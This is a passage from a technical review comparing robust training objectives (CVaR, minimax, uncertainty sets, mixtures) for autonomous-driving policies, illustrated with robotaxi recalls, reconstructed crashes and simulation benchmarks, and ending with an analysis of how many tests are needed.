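Other recalls concern closed roads. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, it issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

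Days earlier, California had barred Waymo from its freeways. The state said that three cars had driven into construction zones and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. To avoid this, the cars would have had to expect cones or an officer's gesture to override the lane markings.

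None of these recalls was about a dangerous move by another driver, so training against more aggressive traffic would probably not have prevented the behavior that led to them.

### When an objective can respond to a hazard

Whether an objective gives weight to a hazard depends largely on whether the nominal model gives that hazard any probability. If the probability is zero, CVaR, KL sets and χ² sets give the hazard no weight, while minimax, mixtures, and total variation or Wasserstein sets can, but only if the designer has included it among the possible behaviors.

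Whether a hazard comes from other people's behavior also matters, because most of the adversaries described so far control only how surrounding vehicles move. They cannot create hazards such as a chain hung across a parking lot, or cause the policy's car to misclassify a pedestrian.

The school-bus incidents suggest that the reward must also count the outcome as bad. Under CAT's reward, a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is rewarded for its progress and receives no penalty. Minimax, CVaR and the other objectives differ in how they combine costs, but none adds a cost the designer left out.

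If the designer adds a penalty for passing a school bus, ordinary expected cost may be enough. Cars rarely meet school buses, but once a car has met one, whether it passes depends on the policy rather than on chance. The simulator can include as many buses as training requires.

### Inattention and honest mistakes

Inattention is common in ordinary traffic. The National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving* reports that observers saw 4.5% of drivers handling an electronic device in 2024, up from 2.2% in 2015. NHTSA, which runs the survey, interprets such figures as the share of drivers handling a device at an average moment during daylight.

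If the 500 Waymo scenes used to train CAT were typical, and each had one other driver nearby, about 22 of those drivers would have been handling a device. The rare event is a driver looking away at a moment that requires a reaction. A motion-forecasting network may therefore have been trained on many distracted drivers without learning how they fail.

The survey can improve the nominal model directly. The previous section's example had one unaware driver in 320. If the 4.5% of drivers handling a device were all unaware of the policy's car, and 32% of them would close the gap, as in that example, the chance of a closed gap would be about 1.4%. The expected cost would then be about 15 for GO and 3.5 for CREEP, so with better data even a policy that minimizes average cost would creep, without needing a more cautious objective. The true share of unaware drivers is probably lower, because people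 look up from their phones.

If the nominal model includes lapses of attention but underestimates their probability, CVaR and all the uncertainty sets can raise their weight. If the model includes none, the designer needs a mixture or a distance that allows behavior outside the model. Mixtures suit inattention better than quantal response does, because the threat of harm doesn't prevent a lapse. Minimax also covers inattention, but it treats every driver as inattentive.

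The robotaxi's own passenger may also make the mistake. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, quotes a report in which a rider opened a rear door into the path of a passing SUV. Among driverless cars sideswiped by a vehicle going the same way, 24% were picking up passengers. An adversary that controls only other vehicles would miss this hazard, and the usual reward would also have to count a collision with an open door.

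### Drivers who break the rules on purpose

A driver who speeds or runs a red light usually gains something by it and doesn't expect a crash. Suppose running a light saves time worth 1, and the driver thinks there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a crash, with a loss of 1000. The expected loss is 0.1, so running the light looks 0.9 better than stopping. A driver with a rationality of 1 would run it 71% of the time.

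Models of limited rationality can therefore represent rule-breaking well, provided they include what drivers gain and what they believe. The driver in the example can be dangerous without choosing wrongly, either by underestimating the chance of a crash or by being willing to impose that risk on other people. A model that gives every driver correct beliefs and a strong dislike of breaking rules would assign almost no probability to red-light running.

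Whether the nominal model contains red-light runners depends on the size of the log. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet vehicles running red lights and pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars. A researcher with 75 minutes of public recordings may have no examples of either. CVaR could therefore work for Waymo but fail for the researcher, even at the same tail level.

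Minimax also accounts for red-light running, but it makes the policy overly cautious. As long as any car on the cross street could run the light, the worst case of entering on green is a crash, so waiting is better. A policy trained this way might enter a busy intersection only when the cross street is empty.

### People the car cannot see

A model that predicts how visible road users will move does not represent a child hidden behind a parked van. None of the objectives can give the child any weight unless the designer adds possible unseen people to the simulation. Once they are added, the choice of objective affects whether the car slows down everywhere or mainly where a child is likely to be.

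Suppose a car can pass the van slowly, at a cost of 1, and always be able to stop in time. Passing at full speed costs 0, or 5000 if a child steps out. Near a school, one van in 10,000 hides a child about to step out. On an industrial street at night, one in a million does. The table gives the cost each objective assigns to passing at full speed, and the car slows down if that cost is above 1.

| Objective | Near the school | On the industrial street |
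|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 10 | 0.1 |
| χ² set, radius 0.01 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| KL set, radius 0.01 | 19 | 8 |
| Mixture, 0.1% dangerous | 5.5 | 5 |
| Minimax | 5000 | 5000 |

With these settings, only CVaR and the χ² set make the car slow down near the school but not on the industrial street. The mixture assigns nearly the same loss in both places because it adds the same share of danger everywhere. A designer could fix this by letting the share vary with location.

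The ranking reverses if the nominal probabilities are wrong, because sensitivity to them is an advantage only when they are roughly right. Suppose the designer estimates the chance of a child on the industrial street from a log with no children in it and sets it to zero. CVaR, the χ² set and the KL set then give that hazard zero weight, while the mixture still makes the car slow down.

Quantal response is of little use here. The van hides the child and the car from each other, so the child doesn't weigh the harm of stepping out against that of staying put.

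### Chains of events

A collision with another car threw the pedestrian in San Francisco into the robotaxi's lane. A model of how pedestrians walk would give almost no probability to a person suddenly moving sideways at that speed, and a model of each road user's choices could not represent the movement because the pedestrian did not choose it.

CVaR, KL sets and χ² sets can add little weight to an event whose probability is zero or close to it. A mixture or minimax adversary could cause the first collision, but only if the simulator also computes where the people and vehicles end up. Limited rationality could explain the first driver's mistake, but not what happened to the pedestrian afterward.

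The hazards an adversary can produce also depend on what it controls. CAT changes the path of one nearby car, so it can cause a chain only if the simulator models how that car affects the others. The adversary of Nie and colleagues can use two attacking cars, which allows some combinations that a single attacker would miss. An adversary with several attackers might also produce chains that unrealistically require strangers to coordinate.

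Harm after the first impact is a separate problem. Many simulated episodes end when the policy's car hits something, and the reward usually counts the collision only once. Such training cannot teach a car to stay still after a collision in case someone is underneath. For any of the objectives to address that hazard, the simulation would have to continue past the collision and the reward would have to count further injury.

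### Unusual objects, signals and the car's own errors

Reports of driverless cars driving into things often involve unusual objects. Espeland analyzed 106 such crashes with no safety driver on board. The car hit debris in 17% of them, a chain, cable or rope in 12%, and an automatic gate arm in 10%. One piece of debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire.

Neither an adversary that chooses other drivers' maneuvers nor an uncertainty set around a model of human drivers can produce these objects. The designer has to add the objects to the simulation or put the uncertainty set around what the car perceives. Ham and Ahn took the second approach with a set that widened for an unfamiliar motorcycle, but the set might not widen for a thin chain that the sensors fail to detect.

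Police hand signals come from a person who is trying to help. Training against a zero-sum opponent doesn't teach a policy what these signals mean, just as it doesn't teach the meaning of a headlight flash. Minimax training with a hostile traffic officer could even teach a policy to ignore officers. To learn to follow signals, a policy needs realistic examples and a penalty for disobeying them.

In Tempe, the car misclassified a person who was already on the road. Training with simulated pedestrians who behaved more dangerously would not have corrected this if the simulator always gave the policy the correct label. The adversaries in IGCARL and CARRL corrupt the policy's observations, but they select the most damaging changes. Real perception errors have causes such as darkness or an unusual shape, and they can last for several seconds. A better test would use errors recorded from the car's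 own sensors, with a mixture or an uncertainty set to allow for errors not yet recorded.

### People who want the robotaxi to fail

Some people do deliberately interfere with robotaxis. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilized them by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Other drivers may block a robotaxi, or brake-check it by stopping suddenly in front of it. The objection that other drivers are not opponents is much weaker in these cases.

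Motive is hard to infer from crash data because NHTSA's categories describe only how the vehicles moved. If a robotaxi hit a car that had brake-checked it, the crash would be recorded as an ordinary rear-end crash with the robotaxi as the striking vehicle. Wiacek counted only six such crashes without a safety driver, so brake-checking can have caused at most six of them. It could also have caused crashes in which the robotaxi braked in time but was hit by the car behind.

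Even hostile people rarely share a zero-sum adversary's objective. Someone blocking a robotaxi usually wants to delay it or be a nuisance, and doesn't want to be in a crash. An adversary rewarded only for collisions would not represent this behavior. A suitable adversary would be rewarded for delaying the robotaxi and penalized for its own collisions. This payoff is among those that no study has tested separately.

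Caution can make blocking easier. In the merge example, a policy that always waits loses 5 each time someone closes the gap. If a driver blocks it twenty times in a row, it loses 100, the same as in one collision while creeping. People who learn that a robotaxi always gives way may start to exploit it, so a minimax policy trained to avoid collisions could encourage blocking, the behavior it handles worst.

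This also limits the use of driving logs. Logs of human-driven cars record how people treat human drivers, and a radius calculated from the number of samples doesn't account for people behaving differently when the car has no driver. CVaR doesn't account for hostile drivers either if the nominal model contains none. A mixture can include them, but it needs a separate estimate of how common they are. No driving policy handles a cone on the hood better than any other, so the operator has to provide the remedy.

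### Hazards and objectives compared

The table applies these tests to each kind of hazard. Its entries are mostly based on analysis, because few experiments have compared objectives on the same hazard. "If listed" means the designer has put the hazard in the simulation, even if its nominal probability is zero.

| Hazard | Others' behavior? | In the nominal model? | Minimax | Uncertainty set | CVaR | Mixture | Limited rationality |
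|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention or error | Yes | Usually, but often too rare | Yes, but treats every driver as inattentive | Yes; KL and χ² only if the model contains lapses | Yes, if the model contains lapses | Yes; the share does not fall as harm grows | Too little, because harm deters errors |
| Deliberate rule-breaking | Yes | In large logs | Yes, but may wait at green lights | Yes; KL and χ² only if the model contains it | Yes, if the model contains it | Yes, if listed | Yes, with realistic gains and beliefs |
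| Hidden road users | Partly | Only if the model adds unseen people | If listed, but slows everywhere | If listed; χ² adapts best to location | Yes, if the estimated chance is above zero | If listed; the share should vary by place | No, the person is not weighing the harm |
| Chains of events | Partly | Rarely | If the simulator can produce them | Total variation or Wasserstein, if listed | Not at zero probability | If the simulator can produce them | Only the first driver's mistake |
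| Unusual objects and signals | Signals only | Rarely | Objects if listed; wrong for helpful signals | Only if it covers objects or perception | Only if the model contains them | If listed | No |
| The car's own misreading | No | Not in a model of drivers | Only if the adversary alters observations | Only if it covers perception | Only if simulated perception makes errors | If perception errors are listed | No |
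| Deliberate hostility | Yes | Rarely in logs of human-driven cars | Yes, if the adversary also seeks delay | Total variation or Wasserstein, if listed | Only if the model contains it | If listed, with a separate estimate | Yes, if drivers gain from hindering the car |

Only a few of these cells have experimental evidence, mainly from Zhao and Soatto's tests with jaywalkers and a red-light runner and Ham and Ahn's tests with an unfamiliar obstacle. The sensor attacks that Fan, Wei and their colleagues study involve misreading, but an attacker causes it deliberately. The entries for chains of events, helpful signals and hostility toward robotaxis are based on reasoning alone.

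## Testing a trained policy on hazards it has not seen

A designer can check these judgments by training policies that differ only in their objective and testing them on hazards absent from their training. These hazards can come from adversaries built for other methods, rare events in driving logs, and reconstructions of real crashes. The policies also need tests in ordinary traffic, because a policy that hardly moves can avoid almost every crash.

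### Adversaries from other methods

A policy usually looks best against the adversary it trained with. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which introduced SAGE, shows this by training policies against three adversaries and on replayed logs, then running every policy on scenes from all three adversaries.

| Training traffic | Crash rate in SAGE's scenes | In CAT's scenes | In hand-written scenes | Route completed in SAGE's scenes |
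|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 69% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% | 58% |
| Hand-written adversary | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% | 50% |
| Replayed logs | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% | 62% |

In each kind of scene, the policy trained on it has the lowest crash rate, but the lead is sometimes small. In CAT's scenes, CAT's policy leads SAGE's by only 0.9 points, and the results vary by 4 or 5 points. ADV-0's policies did better than CAT's even in CAT's traffic.

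To compare two policies fairly, a tester should use an adversary that neither policy trained against. In such tests, SAGE's policy crashed less than CAT's in the hand-written scenes, and less than the policy trained against the hand-written adversary in CAT's scenes.

Attacks designed for other policies may still miss a weakness peculiar to the new one. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) therefore adapts its adversary to the policy under test. Against a planner that keeps strictly to its lane, 43% of collisions were side impacts, mostly from aggressive cut-ins. Against a simple car-following planner, collisions were spread over more types. The study also measured how much adversarial training helped on held-out scenes and at twice the adversary's original intensity. A tester comparing objectives could do the same for each finished policy, giving every adversary equal computation.

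### Rare events from real logs

Rare events mined from logs, such as the near misses in the ADV-0 paper, don't depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like. But replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the policy's car does. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *AETHER* by rebuilding recorded scenes in a simulator and running four planners in them, once with replayed traffic and once with cars that brake when something blocks their path.

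With replayed traffic, 39% to 47% of episodes ended in a collision. In most of these, a recorded car drove into a planner's car that had left its original path. Of the collisions that were not the planner's fault, 98% were rear-end, and only 6% followed hard braking by the planner. Reactive traffic cut the number of episodes with such collisions from 195 to 9 out of 656.

Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues conclude that replay undercounts them, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so there may be no real difference. The four planners ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic.

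Replay is a particular problem when comparing objectives, because cautious policies tend to fall behind the recorded driver and into the path of the car following. Counting those collisions penalizes caution for crashes that a real follower would usually prevent, but leaving them out hides a drawback of caution, since some followers do fail to brake. The fault rule that Li and colleagues use hides this drawback because it clears any planner whose car was stationary or was struck from behind by a faster vehicle, even if the car had stopped for no reason.

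Reactive traffic can make a policy look safer than it is, because the simulated drivers following it are always attentive. The choice of traffic model can also affect results more than the choice of policy. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few simple car-following vehicles, about half of the episodes changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse, compared with 5% to 6% from random variation between runs. The replacement also changed the number of cars, so the difference in how they drove was not the only cause.

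*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based traffic of the nuPlan benchmark with traffic learned from data, which should be more realistic. However, *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that the models that best imitate recorded driving are not always the best at reacting to a test car that departs from the log. When the test car did so, learned traffic had far fewer collisions than replayed traffic, but still markedly more than when the car followed the log. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison with at least two traffic models to check whether the ranking of objectives holds.

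Testers can also add human error to reactive traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives simulated drivers lapses of attention and adjusts the probabilities of these lapses until the rate, types and locations of crashes match Michigan's records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives each kind of error its own factor and uses a program to search for the factors that bring the simulated crash types closest to the recorded ones.

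Traffic like this could show how often inattentive drivers would run into the back of a cautious car. But matching the crash totals does not prove the errors are realistic, because different errors can lead to the same type of crash. The records also come from drivers reacting to other people, who may brake differently from a driving policy.

### Reconstructed crashes

Real crashes provide test hazards that do not have to be invented. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) tested Waymo's software on fatal crashes from 2008 through 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's service area. Outside engineers, who did not know the purpose of the study, reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other evidence. After exclusions, 72 crashes remained.

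The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. They distinguished the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, from the responder, who had to react to it. They adjusted the Waymo car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Without this adjustment, the software would often have prevented the crash by accident, because a car that obeys the speed limit arrives at a different time. The other driver never took evasive action. The researchers ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

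| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score as initiator is weak evidence about a training objective. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough room, and almost any competent policy would avoid most of those mistakes. The three unchanged crashes cannot be used to compare objectives either, because in each of them another vehicle struck the car from behind, in one case while it was waiting at a red light.

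Of the 32 crashes that the software avoided as responder, 20 required neither sharp steering nor braking harder than 0.5 g. In the other 12, and in four cases that still ended in a collision, the outcome depended on an emergency maneuver. In all four collisions, another vehicle turned left across the car's path. Braking reduced the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7% in one case but only from 48% to 37% in another.

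Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software in those 16 cases with a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are always on the danger. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model prevented 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. Waymo had already reported the same figures in a 2022 white paper of the same name.

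The model driver starts from the same speed and position as Waymo's car, so the comparison covers only the emergency response. A comparison of training objectives should instead run each policy through the whole encounter, because a cautious policy may gain most of its safety by slowing down before there is an emergency.

The five repetitions gave nearly identical results, which shows that the simulator is consistent but not that the outcome would stay the same if the crash changed slightly. Scanlon and colleagues say that the software avoided some intersection crashes by small margins. A stronger test would vary the other driver's speed and timing within the limits of the evidence and count how often each policy avoids the crash. Even thousands of these variations would not be independent tests, because they would all come from the same 72 crashes.

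In simulation, the only crashes that Waymo's software could not prevent or make less severe were those in which its car was struck from behind. Later road data support this result, as front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. But Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that past human crashes do not include new kinds of crashes, such as those in which a driver misreads what an automated car is about to do.

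Newer tools are meant to produce such tests in larger numbers. *TRACE* (2026) turns accident reports and road maps into scenes for the CARLA simulator. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) generates crashes in which the other driver forms an intention, notices the danger and reacts before the impact.

That second paper also has evidence on the zero-sum question. In real crashes, drivers brake increasingly hard as the collision approaches. In scenarios from two earlier generators, LD-scene and Strive, the other car mostly keeps accelerating into the policy's car. A policy tested only against such cars never benefits from the other driver trying to avoid the crash, and may never learn how that changes the situation.

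These reconstructions are useful as a test only if the developer keeps them out of training. Waymo considers every collision it observes for its scenario database, which makes sense for improving a product. But once designers have tuned a policy on a crash, that crash no longer shows how the policy handles new hazards.

### The price in ordinary traffic

A tester can measure the drawbacks of a cautious policy by running each policy through ordinary reactive traffic and recording travel time, unfinished routes, hard braking per mile and rear-end collisions in which the policy's car is hit. SAGE's paper reports speed and comfort, but its main figures for them come from adversarial scenes, where stopping may be the right response, so they do not show how the policy drives in ordinary traffic.

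Earlier braking can cause collisions. In the more than 13,000 test scenarios described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), a software release that braked earlier had more simulated collisions than the release before it. In some situations, it slowed down where the previous release would have passed safely. Zhao and Soatto's planner also had to choose between slowing down and passing the slow jaywalker.

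Waymo judged the release by its total number of collisions and by comparison with a reference driver. In the comparison, the change added only one collision, because slowing instead of passing also affected when the reference driver began to react. When the reference driver inherits the policy's approach, the comparison can therefore hide the harm done by a bad approach. Total collisions should appear alongside any such comparison.

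When another vehicle hits the policy's car from behind, a tester can replay the collision with the policy's last braking maneuver removed. If the collision no longer happens and there was nothing to brake for, the policy contributed to it.

### When the score decides the winner

Ranking policies by the measure that one of them was trained on gives that policy an advantage. The merge example is the extreme case, where the choice of score alone determines the result.

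| Score per merge | GO | CREEP | WAIT | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1.49 | 2.20 | 5 | GO |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 7.45 | 2.98 | 5 | CREEP |
| Worst cost | 1000 | 100 | 5 | WAIT |

The action that wins on each score is the one that training on that score would select, so a paper could report only accurate numbers and still show any of the three objectives winning.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) has a similar example with a pedestrian. One of the car's possible trajectories has a lower average collision score than another (0.225 versus 1.75) but a higher worst score (225 versus 175). By the paper's formulas, the first trajectory is better by CVaR at tail levels above about 0.0013, and the second is better below that.

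A plain crash rate avoids favoring one objective but loses too much information. GO and CREEP both lead to one collision per 1,000 merges, but the collision after GO is ten times as harmful. Measuring the harm from crashes separately from all other penalties is more informative.

| Average cost per merge | GO | CREEP | WAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in crashes | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Delay and other costs | 0.49 | 2.096 | 5 |

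None of the three is best on both measures. Readers who accept the original weights will prefer GO. Those who would multiply the weight on crashes by between about 1.8 and 29 will prefer CREEP, and those who would multiply it by more than 29 will prefer WAIT. Reporting both rows lets readers apply their own weights.

### Comparing whole curves

In the merge example, CVaR, total variation sets, KL penalties and mixtures can each produce GO, CREEP or WAIT, depending on the tail level, radius, temperature or weight the designer chooses. CVaR at α = 0.05 produces WAIT and a total variation set of radius 0.01 produces CREEP, but this difference comes entirely from the settings.

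A fair comparison requires training policies with each objective at several settings and plotting their crash harm against travel time. One objective is better if its policies cause less crash harm at every travel time the designer would accept. If the curves cross, which objective is better depends on how much delay is acceptable. If the curves coincide, the objectives differ only in how cautious a policy each produces at a given setting, and the designer can choose whichever is easier to train.

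The tests need hazards that differ in kind and rarity for the curves to separate. For example, a test with the parked van on only one of the two streets could not show which objectives make the car slow down only near the school.

Policies with similar crash rates can differ in speed and route completion. In SAGE's scenes, the policy trained against the hand-written adversary crashed in 33% of runs, compared with 31% for SAGE's own policy. But it drove a third slower and completed only 50% of the route on average, compared with 69%. Comparing the two at the same speed would require results from more settings of each method.

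The designer should choose settings on one group of scenes and report results on another. Four objectives with five settings each give 20 policies and 190 pairs to compare. Even if all the policies were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would appear different by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

### How many tests are enough

A test with no crashes does not prove that the crash rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no crashes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

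(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Waymo's 52 simulations as initiator, all without a failure, are thus consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.6% in crashes of that kind. Fan and colleagues used 200 test runs. If a policy completes that many without a crash, its crash rate could still be as high as 1.5%. These bounds apply only to traffic like that in the test, so crash-free runs against an adversary do not give a crash rate for real roads.

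By the same rule, road testing can reveal little about death rates. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the US rate at 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, a fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death, or about 272 million if compared with the full-year 2025 rate of 1.10. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would fall short of both, even with no deaths.

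Showing an improvement takes much longer if the fleet does have fatal crashes. The fleet would need to drive about 18 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the national rate, even if every death occurred independently. No developer can choose a training objective this way, so simulated tests matter despite their biases.

Detecting small differences in crash rate also requires large simulated tests. Suppose one policy crashes in 1.2% of scenes and another in 0.8%, a reduction of one third. Wei and colleagues used 500 runs per training seed. In 500 runs each, the two policies would be expected to crash 6 and 4 times. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 9,700 independent scenes per policy, and a 90% chance requires about 13,000.

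Running both policies on the same scenes reduces the number of scenes needed, because some scenes cause both to crash. If both crash in 0.6% of scenes, about 3,900 scenes are enough for an 80% chance. Importance sampling can reduce the number further when the nominal model is good.

Testing on more scenes does not reduce the variation between training runs, though. With five random seeds per method and the 2.4-point spread of ADV-0's main experiments, a difference in crash rate of less than about 3.5 points could be due to chance, no matter how many scenes the tester runs. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% probability would require about a dozen seeds per method.

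### Comparisons on the same benchmark

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train risk-sensitive, distributionally robust and minimax policies and compare all three on the same driving benchmark. Most papers compare a new method with others of its own kind. SAGE and ADV-0 were compared mainly with other ways of generating dangerous traffic. Fan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both chose their baselines from ordinary reinforcement learning, methods with safety constraints and methods that resist sensor attacks. Neither comparison included a method based on CVaR or an uncertainty set around traffic.

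The experiment by Zhao and Soatto comes closest, comparing average cost, CVaR, worst case and a mixture in the same scenes. But it used these objectives to choose a plan while driving, not to train a policy, and it left out methods that train on adversarial scenes prepared in advance. It also has only three points on the CVaR curve, none between α = 0.5 and the worst case.

Ham and Ahn compared CVaR with and without an uncertainty set, but they too tested a planner, and only with stationary obstacles.

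Comparing published methods by name would not fill the gap, because many of them combine several objectives. The planner of Nie and colleagues trains against adversaries, but it also uses CVaR to combine its one-attacker and two-attacker scenes. If the two-attacker scene is worse and its probability p is below the tail level τ, its weight rises from p to p/τ. A good result could therefore come from the attackers, the CVaR weighting or both.

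A direct comparison would change only the objective and keep the policy network, learning algorithm, nominal traffic model and amount of training the same. Testing four objectives with five settings and 12 seeds would require 240 training runs. ADV-0's main experiment used 150, with five kinds of training traffic, six algorithms and five seeds.
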